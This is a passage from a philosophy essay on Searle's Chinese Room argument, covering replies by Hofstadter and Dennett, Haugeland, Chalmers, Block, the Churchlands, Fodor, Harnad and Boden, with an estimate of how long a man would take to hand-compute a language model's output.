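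Someone who believes in virtual minds could accept that understanding depends on pages the man never reads. Part of understanding a language is being able to deal with questions that nobody happens to ask, and the man can no longer do this once the pages are burned. The same claim about felt experience is much harder to accept, because it seems strange that whether someone is in pain now could depend on unread paper. Maudlin's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that a virtual mind has experiences than to the claim that it understands Chinese. Harnad would not have separated understanding from experience, since he held that only beings capable of conscious understanding can understand anything.

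## What changing the room's material, size and speed shows

Hofstadter and Dennett suspected that readers judge the Chinese Room partly by features that have little to do with understanding, such as how slowly the man works. In the 1981 "Reflections", they therefore treated Searle's story as one output of an imaginary thought-experiment generator with five knobs. One knob sets the material of the simulation, which might be neurons, water pipes, paper, or toilet paper and stones. Another sets whether the simulation copies a brain down to single particles, down to cells and synapses (the junctions between neurons), or only at the level of the concepts and ideas that AI researchers work with. The other three set the simulation's physical size, the nature of the "demon" that carries out the steps, and the demon's speed. The demon may be large or tiny and need not be alive.

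In his 1980 commentary on Searle's article, Haugeland imagined a case that differs from the Chinese Room in all five respects. A woman's neurons have stopped sending neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across synapses, but a tiny demon lives in her brain. Whenever a neuron would have released its chemicals, the demon stimulates the next neuron just as the chemicals would have. He moves between synapses in trillionths of a second, fast enough that her brain carries on exactly as if she were healthy. Haugeland asked Searle whether she still thinks.

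Hofstadter and Dennett then enlarged the woman's brain to the size of the Earth and slowed the demon down to a human pace.

| Knob | Chinese Room | Haugeland's case | Enlarged brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | paper and symbols | neurons and chemicals | neurons and chemicals |
| What the simulation copies | concepts and ideas | firing of neurons | firing of neurons |
| Size | a room | a brain | the Earth |
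| Demon | human-sized | tiny | human-sized |
| Speed | one operation every few seconds | fast enough to keep up with a brain | human pace |

### The woman and her demon

Searle answered that the woman does think, because her neurons "still have the right causal powers" and "just need some help from the demon". This surprised Hofstadter and Dennett, because in the Chinese Room Searle had told readers to consult the man and disregard whatever the simulated woman said in Chinese. Now he was listening to the woman and disregarding the demon, whom they imagined yelling that she was merely a puppet. They thought the two cases had the same structure, with her synapses corresponding to the bits of paper, the layout of her brain to the program, and stimulating a synapse to writing a Chinese symbol. They declined to guess whom Searle would listen to if the brain were as big as the Earth, but said that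 if the systems reply was convincing for the small brain, it should be for the large one too.

Searle's two answers are consistent. He trusts the woman because she still has neurons, which he believes produce understanding. He consults the man in the room because nothing else there has a brain. The correspondence between the two cases leaves out this difference, which is the one that matters to Searle.

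But his answer about the woman means he accepts that someone can understand English even though an agent inside her, whose work she needs, has no idea what she is talking about. The demon's ignorance is no evidence about whether she understands, so the ignorance of a worker inside a system does not by itself show that the system understands nothing. Searle could point out that the demon only passes signals along, while the man does all the work in the room. That is a real difference, but Searle based his answer on the woman's neurons instead.

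Size by itself should make no difference on either side's view. A larger brain need not even be slower. *Minds and Material Composition*, a paper that considers separating neurons and relaying their signals, notes that electrical and optical signals travel much faster than neural ones, so a long fibre-optic link could carry a signal as quickly as a short nerve fibre. The link would not have to carry neurotransmitters, only the command to release them from a supply kept at each end. If a brain spread out in this way seems less likely to understand anything, that impression reflects how we picture minds.

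### Water pipes and silicon chips

Searle had already changed the material when he answered the brain simulator reply. Its supporters propose a program that copies the sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain as the speaker reads a story. Searle imagines the man operating a network of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. When Chinese symbols come in, the man uses an English program to look up which valves to turn on and off, and the Chinese answer eventually comes out at the other end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If someone thinks the two together might, he replies that the man could do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination.

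The pipes copy a brain's activity as closely as Haugeland's demon maintains it, and in both cases an ignorant agent operates every connection. Searle's different verdicts therefore depend on the material. He says the pipes reproduce only the formal structure of the firings, not the causal properties by which a brain produces mental states. But he accepts that the woman in Haugeland's case understands, even though no chemicals cross between her neurons. If neurons have causal powers that pipes lack, those powers must come from something inside the cells.

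In his commentary on Searle, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagines integrated circuits replacing your brain cells one by one, each responding to inputs exactly as the cell did. You would go on speaking as you do now, but on the view Pylyshyn attributes to Searle, "you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". Hofstadter and Dennett quoted this passage to show that Searle has no clear way to tell when meaning has disappeared.

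Searle thought silicon might have the causal powers that produce meaning, so he was not committed to the view that chips would make meaning disappear. He denied only that silicon could have those powers just because it ran a program. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) quotes him as saying that someone could open up your head right now and find silicon chips, and that no purely logical constraint rules out any particular substance. According to Dennett, Searle thought this discovery would prove to you, but to nobody else, that chips can produce intentionality. Dennett found this a strange sort of empirical question, since nobody could share the evidence.

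In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle described what gradual replacement might be like for the patient. He imagines that doctors treat your failing brain by putting in more and more chips, and he considers three outcomes:

- Your mental life continues unchanged.
- Your conscious experience shrinks while your behaviour stays the same. You want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice calmly saying that you see a red object.
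- Your mental life continues, but you become paralysed, and the doctors conclude that you have died.

Searle doubted that silicon could do everything neurons do, but he regarded this as an empirical opinion. He used the three outcomes to argue that behaviour and mental life are only causally connected, so either could in principle occur without the other.

Chalmers objected to the second outcome. Suppose that half your neurons are left and that the chips send them exactly the signals the lost neurons would have sent. The remaining neurons then do what they would have done in a healthy brain, so nothing in the system has changed that could amount to a new, terrified belief that you are going blind. The loss of some causal power might explain why an experience disappears, but it is much harder to see how it could explain why a new thought appears.

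Chalmers's own argument, which he published as "fading qualia" and included in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), tries to show that experience would survive the replacement. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) It goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of you, with the same organization as your brain down to the level of single neurons, has no experience at all.
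2. A series of intermediate cases connects you to this copy, each with one more chip than the last.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience either stops suddenly or fades away gradually.
4. If it stops suddenly, replacing one neuron makes the difference between full experience and none, which is hard to believe.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series has only faint, washed-out experiences, but sincerely says and judges that he sees bright red. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he experiences.
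6. This is also hard to believe, so the silicon copy probably does have experience.

People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind. Chalmers answers that these patients' brains process information wrongly, while the person in the middle of the series has no such problem. This is a fair answer, but steps 4 and 5 still rely on what we find believable about cases that nobody has encountered, which is the kind of evidence Hofstadter and Dennett distrust when Searle uses it.

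Chalmers extended the series to the Chinese Room. Tiny demons replace the chips, then take over their neighbours' work until one demon does everything and records the neurons' states on slips of paper. The result is a Chinese Room whose program simulates a Chinese speaker's neurons. If no step removes the understanding, this room understands Chinese. Searle has already accepted one such step, since Haugeland's demon carries every signal in the woman's brain. He can reject the step where something other than a neuron takes over a neuron's work, but he would then need to explain what the neuron contributed apart from its effects on its neighbours.

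The argument covers only programs that copy a brain's organization in great detail, so it does not support the claim that Schank's program understood stories. But Searle said that no program could be sufficient for understanding, so one exception would prove him wrong. Chalmers also claims only that the right organization brings experience with it under our world's laws of nature. He would agree that he has not proved this for every conceivable world.

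### Control powers and the two locomotives

In a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett had put a similar challenge to Searle, about whole brains instead of single cells. He agreed that a program on its own has no causal powers, but pointed out that a running program connected to the world has many. A computer that runs an oil refinery really controls it and does not just simulate controlling it. Dennett called these abilities control powers. He reported that Searle had admitted in conversation that a silicon chip could in principle duplicate all the control powers of a human brain, as could a contraption made of beer cans if it ran fast enough. Such a device could direct everything a human body does, but Searle still thought the body might have no mind, because the device might lack some further causal power.

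Dennett asked where the effects of this further power would appear. Searle had granted that behaviour would be the same, including what the body says about its own feelings, so the effects would not appear there. If they appeared only in the subject's own consciousness, they would not sound physical, but Searle insisted that they were. If they were physical, outsiders ought to be able to detect them, at least with a neuroscientist's instruments.

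Searle replied by comparing two locomotives, one steam and one electric. They can haul a train equally fast and far, although they work quite differently. He found it no more mysterious that two systems could behave alike when only one has mental states. He also thought that behaviourism led Dennett to look only at external effects.

The locomotives answer part of Dennett's challenge. Anyone can open them up and see the difference, just as anyone can tell a brain from a pile of beer cans, so the causes of the further power need not be hidden. But the comparison doesn't show that the beer cans lack a mind. Both locomotives pull the train, though only one boils water. The beer cans understand if understanding is like pulling the train, but not if it is like boiling water. Searle has shown that two things can do the same job in different ways, but not that understanding is part of how a brain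 does its job rather than part of the job itself.

In 1987 Dennett pressed the point by asking how Searle knows, if behaviour and control powers are not enough, that left-handers' brains don't merely imitate the brains that produce real intentionality. Searle's 1980 paper contains an answer. It says we attribute mental states to apes and dogs because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because we can see that they are made of stuff like ours. Searle would also attribute mental states to a sufficiently humanlike robot, until he learned that a man inside it was handling uninterpreted symbols according to rules. Left-handers meet both criteria, but Searle offers no test for something that behaves like us and has computer chips in its head, which meets only the first.

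### Fast thinking

Dennett also argued in *Fast Thinking* that he could take the brain's biology seriously without agreeing with Searle. He distinguished two claims that people tend to confuse:

- (S) No program by itself could produce mental phenomena with content, as a brain does.
- (D) No electronic digital computer could be programmed to control swift, intelligent activity as a human brain does.

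Searle holds S, which Dennett considered incoherent. Dennett was not convinced of D, but he thought it foolish to bet against it, because intelligence depends on speed. A creature that takes too long to work out what is happening around it can't look after itself, however clever its conclusions are.

Dennett argues from examples of designs that are possible in principle but slow. In a flat, two-dimensional brain, the wires could not cross, but signals could take turns at the intersections, like cars at traffic lights. Similarly, a computer that does one thing at a time can calculate whatever a parallel computer can, but it may take far too long. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski had estimated that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, about 100,000 times as many as the fastest parallel computers of the 1980s. If the molecules inside each neuron also processed information, Dennett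 thought that electronic simulations might never be fast enough. He called this last suggestion "inconclusive at best". The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás had told him that the effects of single molecules would spread too slowly to be of use. Sejnowski also doubted that existing electronics could match the brain's speed, but a supercomputer made of electronic chips passed 10^15 operations per second in 2008, so his figure no longer gives much support to D.

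Dennett then compares two machines that run the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. The slow one might consist of beer cans tied together with string. Both compute the same thing, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world, so he says we may call it literally a mind and withhold that "honorific" from the slow one. He thinks speed matters only relative to the environment, and that slowing the outside world down would have the same effect as speeding up the machine, if that made sense.

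Dennett is right that the slow machine could not cross a road, but the Chinese Room only exchanges written messages, and a patient correspondent can wait. If an answer that took a second would express understanding, it is hard to see why the same answer, produced by the same steps, would not if it took twelve days. Dennett's position is also awkward for his reply to Searle, because a man working by hand is far slower than the imagined beer-can machines. By Dennett's standard, the room would not have a mind, and Searle would have been right about it, though for the wrong reason. Dennett's version of strong AI requires a program that runs fast enough, while in the version Searle attacked, the right program is sufficient whatever runs it.

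Dennett and Searle discussed this chapter again in a 1995 exchange in The New York Review of Books. Dennett claimed that it had shown all three premises of Searle's derivation to be false. Searle reread it and disagreed. Dennett had written that Searle's real subject was consciousness rather than semantics, because his case depends on what the man in the room can tell from his own point of view. Searle replied that the man doesn't understand Chinese at all, consciously or unconsciously, because syntax is not sufficient for semantics. But Dennett is right about Searle's evidence, because the man can report only what he is conscious of, so his testimony alone can't rule out unconscious understanding.

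### How long one word would take

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett wrote out part of a conversation that the room ought to be able to have. The judge tells a joke about an Irishman who gets three wishes from a genie. The Irishman asks for a pint of Guinness, finds that the glass keeps refilling itself, and asks for another one just like it. The room replies that it laughed in spite of itself but finds ethnic jokes in bad taste, and when the judge insists, it explains why the joke works. A program that could do this would need to know about drinking, wishes, manners, and what the judge probably already knows. In *Living on the Edge* (1993), Dennett pointed out that Searle had brought such imaginary programs into the debate by allowing his opponents any program they liked, and that he was only describing what that included.

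We can use today's language models to estimate how much work the man would have to do. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a short word or part of a word. Its parameters are the numbers that determine how it computes the next token from the text so far. A "dense" model uses every parameter for every token, usually in about one multiplication and one addition, so a dense model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token. A man who performed one operation a second and never slept would need about 6,300 years to produce a single token and nearly 127,000 years to produce an answer of 20 tokens. With 500 parameters on each page, his rule book would be 200 million pages long.

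Hofstadter and Dennett wrote that the simulated woman's answers would come once a century, with luck. In a century, the man could perform about 3.2 billion operations, less than 2% of what he would need for one token. So they understated how much faster he would have to be to carry out a program of this size.

In *The Mystery of Consciousness*, Searle (1995) answered that such difficulties miss the point. He compared raising them to rejecting Einstein's thought experiment about a traveller at 90% of the speed of light because we can't build the rocket. Damper's reply to the comparison with riding on a beam of light applies here too, since Einstein, unlike Searle, had a theory to work from.

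The estimate makes step 3 of Searle's argument, that the man understands no Chinese, even more certain, but it weakens the case for step 4, that a computer running the program has nothing relevant that he lacks. Nobody could see that a story is about a hamburger by doing 200 billion multiplications and additions, most of which he would forget long before finishing. For the same reason, the man's failure to notice any understanding is even weaker evidence about whether the system understands.

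In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), Dennett recommends "turning all the knobs" of a thought experiment, which means varying its details to see whether the same intuition survives. If changing only the speed or size changes our verdict, and neither is relevant to the question, then something about the observer is influencing the verdict. This is a good reason not to trust a strong feeling that the room understands nothing, but also a reason to be careful with the feeling that Haugeland's woman understands, because she has a face and talks at our speed. It does not affect Searle's derivation from axioms, which has no premise about how long anything takes.

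### Why a bigger rule book is not enough

The size of the program makes the intuition less reliable, but size alone does not bring understanding. Block's jukebox, which only looks up stored replies, would need a far bigger book. Suppose its list had to cover only one-message conversations, with each message made up of 100 characters chosen from 3,000 Chinese characters. There are 3,000^100 such messages, or about 10^348. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could store this list even with one entry per atom. Most of the messages are gibberish, but if only one in 10^100 made sense, there would still be about 10^248.

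This list would be vastly bigger than the 200 million pages of the language model, yet it seems much less likely to understand anything. The machine only finds the right entry, without ever combining two pieces of information or working out what follows from a remark. If the rule book in the Chinese Room matters to whether there is any understanding, it must be because of how its parts work together to produce an answer.

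In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block defends what he calls psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could respond alike to everything anyone might say to them, yet only one of them might be intelligent. Block allows that intelligent beings could think differently from us. He imagines Martians who behave just like us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that the Martians' minds work very differently from ours. For example, we might draw conclusions directly from sentences in our own language, while the Martians first translate the sentences into an artificial language that makes the logic explicit. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent.

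Block's view is a problem for anyone who treats good answers as proof of understanding. It is less of a problem for Dennett than it may seem, because in *Fast Thinking* he counts the observable events inside a system as part of its behaviour, and in that sense the lookup machine and a human behave very differently. Block's example doesn't help Searle much, since it shows only that one kind of processing is insufficient, while Searle says that no kind is sufficient. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, disputes even Block's use of the example, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

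Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that the rule book in Searle's room could not be a list of stored answers. A Chinese speaker can ask for the sum of 7,823 and 4,567, or of any other two numbers, and a list of all the answers would need infinitely many entries. Because the rule book is finite, it can answer all these questions only if it contains a method that also works for questions nobody wrote down. Choi thinks the same holds for other open-ended parts of conversation, such as comparisons and hypothetical questions.

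Choi also proposes a way to measure the difference. He divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of its full description in bits. For a list, this ratio falls towards zero as the list gets longer. For a list of replies to every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it is about 10^-400. He estimates that the ordinary method of multiplication takes about 800 bits to describe, including the table for single digits. This description stays the same length as the numbers get longer, while the number of problems the method can solve grows without limit, so the ratio does too. Choi says a system "knows" a subject when its ratio grows in this way.

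Searle's room only has to pass a Turing test, which has to end, so in principle a finite list could cover every question a judge had time to ask. Choi concedes that Block's challenge appears to survive for conversations of limited length, but replies that the list would still be physically impossible. This reply is a good reason to think any rule book people could actually write would have to generalize, but it doesn't prove that every conceivable one would. It also relies on the kind of practical limit that Searle dismissed as irrelevant.

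Even if the rule book generalizes, it need not understand Chinese. The clerk in the earlier example can use her card of eight rules to add two rows of marks of any length, so by Choi's definition she and her card "know" addition. Choi leaves consciousness out of his definition. He says that the rule book must know, because it contains the method that generalizes, but he does not claim that the room as a whole knows anything. Searle could accept that the room uses such a method and still deny that anything there understands Chinese.

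## Whether meaning can come from rule-governed symbols

A rule book that could deal with any new question would still consist of rules about shapes. Searle asked how anything, at any level, gets from the shapes to their meanings, and he wrote in The New York Review of Books that no supporter of the systems reply had begun to show this. He thought nobody could, because syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

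### Two readings of the third axiom

In 1995 Searle wrote that syntax is "not the same as, nor by itself sufficient for, semantics". Only the second claim, that syntax alone is not sufficient for semantics, is controversial.

Hardly anyone disputes that syntax and semantics are different. Nobody could work out from the shapes of the letters in "hamburger" that the word refers to food. Logicians also separate the two when they set up an artificial language. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they choose the symbols and the rules for turning one string into another, and only then say what the symbols stand for. To be sure that the rules never lead from truths to falsehoods, they have to prove it separately.

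Searle's controversial claim is that no process could have semantics just because it had the right syntax. This does not follow from the fact that syntax and semantics differ. Having three equal sides is not the same as having three equal angles, but every triangle with one has the other. A supporter of strong AI can likewise admit that "syntax" and "semantics" mean different things and still hold that any process with the right syntax also has semantics. To refute this, Searle needs an argument that goes beyond the meanings of the two words.

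### The luminous room

In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that the Chinese Room does not understand Chinese. But they thought he could not claim to know that his third axiom was true. This axiom holds that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough to produce meaning. Classical AI, the attempt to build minds from rules for handling symbols, starts from the hypothesis that the axiom is false, so assuming the axiom begs the question. The Churchlands estimated that the axiom already carries "90 percent of the weight" of Searle's conclusion.

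They illustrated this with a parody set in the 1860s, just after the physicist James Clerk Maxwell had suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor are sufficient for it.
4. So electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor are sufficient for it.

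Maxwell's opponent supports the third premise with an experiment. A man in a dark room moves a bar magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves, so there ought to be light, but the room stays dark. The man does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is too low for human eyes by a factor of about 10^15. If he moves the magnet once a second, each wave is about 300,000 kilometres long, while waves of visible light are shorter than a thousandth of a millimetre.

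In the 1860s, people would have laughed at anyone who said that the dark room was full of faint light. Churchland and Churchland think Maxwell could only have insisted that the third premise was false, that the experiment proved nothing about light, and that further research would have to decide. They also give real examples of this sort of mistake. Bishop Berkeley found it unintelligible that sound could consist of compression waves in the air, and Blake and Goethe could not conceive of light as small particles.

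The parody shows that an argument of Searle's form can have a tempting third premise and a false conclusion, but not that meaning is like light. Maxwell had calculated the speed of his waves and found that it matched the measured speed of light, which was a strong reason to believe him before anyone had deliberately produced such waves. Nobody has a similar calculation connecting symbol manipulation with meaning.

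Searle replied in the same issue of *Scientific American* that the two cases are not analogous. Physicists explain light by what electromagnetic radiation causes, and research can discover more about that. Symbols, considered only as symbols, cause nothing except the next step of the program, so there is nothing more to discover about 0s and 1s. He added that if "syntax" means the abstract symbols, it has no physical powers and cannot resemble electromagnetism. If it means the physics of the machine, the analogy holds but does not help strong AI, according to which the physics is irrelevant.

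Searle's dilemma leaves out the causal pattern that most supporters of strong AI have in mind. When a program runs, physical states cause other physical states in a pattern the program specifies. This pattern has effects, unlike the 0s and 1s considered abstractly, but it does not depend on a particular material, unlike the heat that Searle's computer gives off. Searle may be right that no such pattern produces understanding, but his dilemma does not show this.

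Searle defended his view that the third axiom is a logical truth by adding that anyone who tries to imagine the opposite will end up with inconsistencies. His example is the man's symbols, which could also stand for chess moves or stock market predictions. But a process that fits several interpretations is ambiguous, not contradictory. The example still leaves his opponents to explain what makes one interpretation the right one.

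The Churchlands did not expect rules for manipulating symbols to produce a mind. They had more hope for neural networks, in which many simple units exchange signals of varying strength, and they thought Searle's argument did not apply to these. Searle answered with the Chinese gym, a hall full of men who speak only English and act as the units. None of them understands Chinese, and he saw no way for the gym as a whole to learn what any Chinese word means. The Churchlands calculated that a gym modelled on a human brain, with a person for each neuron and a child to run along each connection, would need at least 10^14 people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. They thought we should expect such a system to think unless we had reason to believe otherwise.

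Searle granted that a big enough gym might have mental features that none of its members had, but he said this "has nothing to do with computation". He argued that one man working alone could do the same computation and would not understand Chinese by doing it. His objection was to the idea that computation could produce understanding at a higher level, not to higher-level understanding itself, and it again relied on one man's failure to understand.

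### Recipes and cakes

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers parodied the derivation in a different way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his version goes roughly like this:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. So carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

In the recipe argument, the premises about syntax concern the recipe as a text, while the conclusion concerns what happens when someone bakes. Chalmers thinks Searle similarly confuses a program with running it. As Dennett pointed out, a program on a shelf cannot even add. A computer running the program is a physical system whose voltages cause other voltages, and they are still physical when described as 1s and 0s.

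Searle's derivation needs rewording. If "program" means the text, his conclusion is true, but nobody thinks that a printout understands Chinese. If it means the running process, his first axiom, that programs are syntactic, is misleading, because the process also has electrical properties. He needs the premise that carrying out the right syntax, in any material, is not sufficient for semantics. He plainly believes this, since the man in the room does carry out the program, but the reworded premise no longer looks true by definition.

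Searle could also use the parody to support his own view. He attributed a computer's heat to its physical makeup, and he could likewise attribute a cake's crumbliness to the flour, the butter and the heat of the oven. Someone who followed the same steps with sand would not get a cake. A recipe specifies its ingredients, whereas strong AI holds that the right program would produce a mind whatever hardware ran it.

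Chalmers agrees that cakes depend on their ingredients. He distinguishes properties like crumbliness from properties that depend only on the pattern of causes and effects in a system, and he places the mind in the second group. He bases this on his argument about replacing neurons one at a time, which the cake parody does not strengthen. The parody exposes a gap in Searle's derivation, but whether that gap can be closed depends on what kind of property meaning is.

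### Meaning as relations among symbols

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has proposed that understanding consists in having a rich enough network of relations among internal symbols, and that a computer could have one. He calls this view syntactic semantics. We usually think of meaning as a relation between symbols and things, such as the word "hamburger" and hamburgers. But when a child learns the word, her brain links two internal representations, one of the word's sound and one that comes from seeing and eating hamburgers. If we call both representations symbols, the link is a relation among symbols, and Rapaport uses "syntax" broadly enough to include such relations.

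Rapaport supports this with a regress argument. We often understand one set of symbols by relating it to another we already understand, as the man in the room could do if someone gave him a Chinese-English dictionary. But he would still have to understand English. If that required a third set of symbols, and the third a fourth, and so on, he would never understand anything. Rapaport concludes that we must understand some symbols just through their relations to one another.

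Rapaport also compares the Chinese Room with the early life of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. Her teacher spelled words into her hand, and for some weeks she copied the finger movements without realizing that they named things. Then her teacher spelled "water" into one hand while water from a pump ran over the other. On Rapaport's account, she connected two things already in her mind, the feel of the letters and the feel of the water.

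Relations among symbols do not seem enough to settle what the symbols are about. Suppose a network records only that A stands in some relation to B, and B in the same relation to C. This could describe three floors of a building or three generations of a family. A bigger network rules out many readings, and in practice it may be impossible to find a second reading that fits. But nothing within the network connects it to buildings rather than families. The child's network is connected to things outside it, because hamburgers caused some of her symbols, just as water caused some of Keller's. So the causes of symbols, and not just their relations to one another, seem to settle what they are about.

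Searle generally answered such proposals by saying that links between uninterpreted symbols only give a system more symbols. Rapaport can reply that a brain has the same problem, since everything it learns about hamburgers reaches it as the firing of neurons. This reply makes it harder to dismiss a network of symbols just because everything in it is internal, though it doesn't show that such a network is enough for understanding.

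### The robot reply

Around 1980, many philosophers were coming to think that words and thoughts get their meaning partly from causes outside the head. Hilary Putnam (1981) imagined a brain in a vat that had only ever exchanged signals with a computer. Its word "vat" would not refer to vats, even if it seemed to speak English, because it had never had the right contact with any. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle resisted this view and continued to think of meaning as subjective and connected with consciousness.

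Searle had heard a related objection at Yale. Its supporters imagine the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. The program makes the robot walk, hammer nails and eat. They claim this robot, unlike Schank's computer, would really understand. Its symbol for hamburgers might appear when the camera pointed at a hamburger, and might make the arm reach for it.

Searle answered that the robot reply "tacitly concedes" his point. If the same program understands stories when it controls a robot but not when it runs in a box on a desk, understanding requires something besides the program, namely causal relations with the outside world.

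Some defenders of the robot reply accept that running a program is not enough for thought. Jerry Fodor, one of the main architects of the computational theory of mind, wrote in his 1980 commentary that Searle was certainly right that running the brain's program is not alone enough to have the brain's beliefs. Tim Crane later conceded that if the room needs contact with the world, thinking "cannot be simply symbol manipulation". This concession matters little to them because, in their view, a computer could still think if its program had the right connections to the world. Georges Rey argued that functionalists had never needed to attribute thought to everything that passed a Turing test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sketched a "modest mind" that perceives, draws inferences, and makes decisions based on its goals and its picture of the world.

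Other defenders could deny that they have conceded anything. Searle's definition of strong AI requires the program to have "the right inputs and outputs". If these can only be written symbols, anyone who makes the robot reply gives up strong AI. But if the light from a hamburger can be an input and reaching for it can be an output, they are only specifying which inputs and outputs are right. Searle's point works against anyone who thinks that Schank's computer understood stories about restaurants, but it does little against the claim that a computer could understand because of what it computes and what it is connected to.

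Searle argued that putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs makes no difference. He imagined the man from the Chinese Room inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols the man receives come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the robot's arms and legs, but he does not know this and only matches symbols to symbols. Searle concluded that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

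Hofstadter and Dennett's charge is most effective here. We should expect the man not to know where the symbols come from, whether or not the robot sees anything, just as a cell in the visual part of the brain does not know that its signals come from the eyes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asking the robot in Chinese what it sees, and asking the man the same question in English over the phone. The robot might mention an old friend, while the man would complain about seeing the same four walls. From his answer we learn what he sees, but we would still need another way to find out whether the robot sees anything.

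### What the right connection would be

Fodor accused Searle of a fallacy. Searle had found one causal connection, running through a little man in the robot's head, that does not give the symbols meaning, and he inferred that no connection would. Fodor thought the right connections would be like those between our brains, our senses and the things around us, though he admitted that nobody yet knew what made them right.

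In his published reply to the commentators, Searle answered that it doesn't matter what causes the symbols. Even if a Chinese symbol reached the man only when a certain dish was nearby, this would not let him interpret it as meaning that dish. He would have to be aware of the connection between the two. But awareness of something is itself intentionality, so the explanation would assume what it was supposed to explain.

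This would be a strong objection if the man had to interpret the symbols, but Fodor's view does not require an interpreter. If Fodor is right, a child can think about hamburgers because certain states of her brain have the right connection with hamburgers. She does not need to notice those states or know that hamburgers cause them. Searle asks for someone who reads the symbols, but if understanding always required a reader, that reader would need another reader inside him.

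Fodor's proposal has a more serious difficulty, on which he spent much of the following decade. Suppose the robot's hamburger symbol also appears when the camera points at a plastic hamburger in a shop window. The robot seems to have made a mistake, but if the symbol means whatever causes it, it means "hamburger or plastic hamburger", and the robot was right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. A causal theory of meaning has to specify which causes determine a symbol's meaning, without relying on what the designers or users had in mind. Fodor and others have proposed ways to do this, but none is generally accepted.

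In 1991 Fodor also changed his mind about the man, arguing that in a machine that really runs a program, each symbol must directly cause the next, with no person in between. On this view, the man in the room isn't running the program. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms of his argument, since it implies that the man fails to carry out the program precisely because he sets out to do so. Hayes made a similar claim, which has the same problem. Fodor's 1980 argument is better because it lets him accept that the man runs the program and still deny that this shows anything about other connections.

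### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad, who defended Searle against the believers in virtual minds, agrees with the robot reply that meaning requires contact with the world. In his 1990 paper on what he calls the symbol grounding problem, he imagines trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that is entirely in Chinese. Each string of symbols leads only to other strings, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Someone who already speaks a language might eventually decipher the symbols, as scholars have done with ancient scripts. But Harnad thinks that nobody could learn a first language this way, and that a computer with only symbols is in the same position as someone trying to do so.

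His solution is to connect some of the symbols to abilities that are not symbolic. A system must first form copies of the patterns that objects produce on its senses. It must then pick out the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another, so that it can sort horses from other animals. The names of the kinds it can sort are its basic symbols, which it can combine to get new ones. For example, a system that can recognize horses and stripes could recognize the first zebra it meets after being told that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

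Harnad also explains why Searle's method works on a computer but fails on such a robot. The man can do everything a computer does with symbols and report that he understood nothing. But the robot also has to turn light into signals. If the camera does this for the man, he is not doing everything the robot does, and his report covers only part of it. If he does it himself by looking at the hamburger, he sees the hamburger. Searle could object that once the camera has produced its signals, the rest is symbol manipulation again. Harnad, though, thinks that sorting sensory input is part of what gives the symbols their meaning, and a program that receives only the finished output of the senses leaves out that sorting.

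Grounding explains how a robot's use of a symbol could depend on what is in front of it, without anyone having to interpret the symbol, but it is less clear whether this amounts to understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even Harnad argued in 2012 that a robot with grounded symbols would still lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding. The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt were more confident, arguing in 2002 that some existing programs already understood words because the programs had learned to associate them with things detected through sensors. They and Harnad disagree less about what such machines can do than about whether the word "understand" also requires experience.

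### Boden's escape

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, gave two answers to Searle in "Escaping from the Chinese Room" (1988). In one, a version of the robot reply, she charges Searle with confusing levels of description. She argues that he expects the man in the robot to understand, although the man takes the place of the robot's brain. Like Dennett, Boden says that people, not their brains, understand English.

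Boden calls her other answer the English reply. The man in the room does understand the rules, which are in English. Searle treats this as incidental, but Boden thinks it corresponds to something in a computer. When an instruction to fetch a number reaches the processor, the machine fetches the number, so the instruction is more than a shape to the machine. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she says that such consequences give a program "a toehold in semantics", though this semantics is causal and does not yet consist in referring to things.

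Searle and Boden both accept that a running program has the power to produce its next step. Boden thinks this power alone is a reason not to call programs purely syntactic. But it only explains how a symbol could mean an instruction such as "fetch this" or "compare these". The symbol for hamburgers in the stories is not an instruction, and no amount of fetching and comparing connects it with food. Boden therefore thinks a language also requires causal connections between words and the world, so the English reply needs the robot reply to support it.

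### What attaches meaning in a brain

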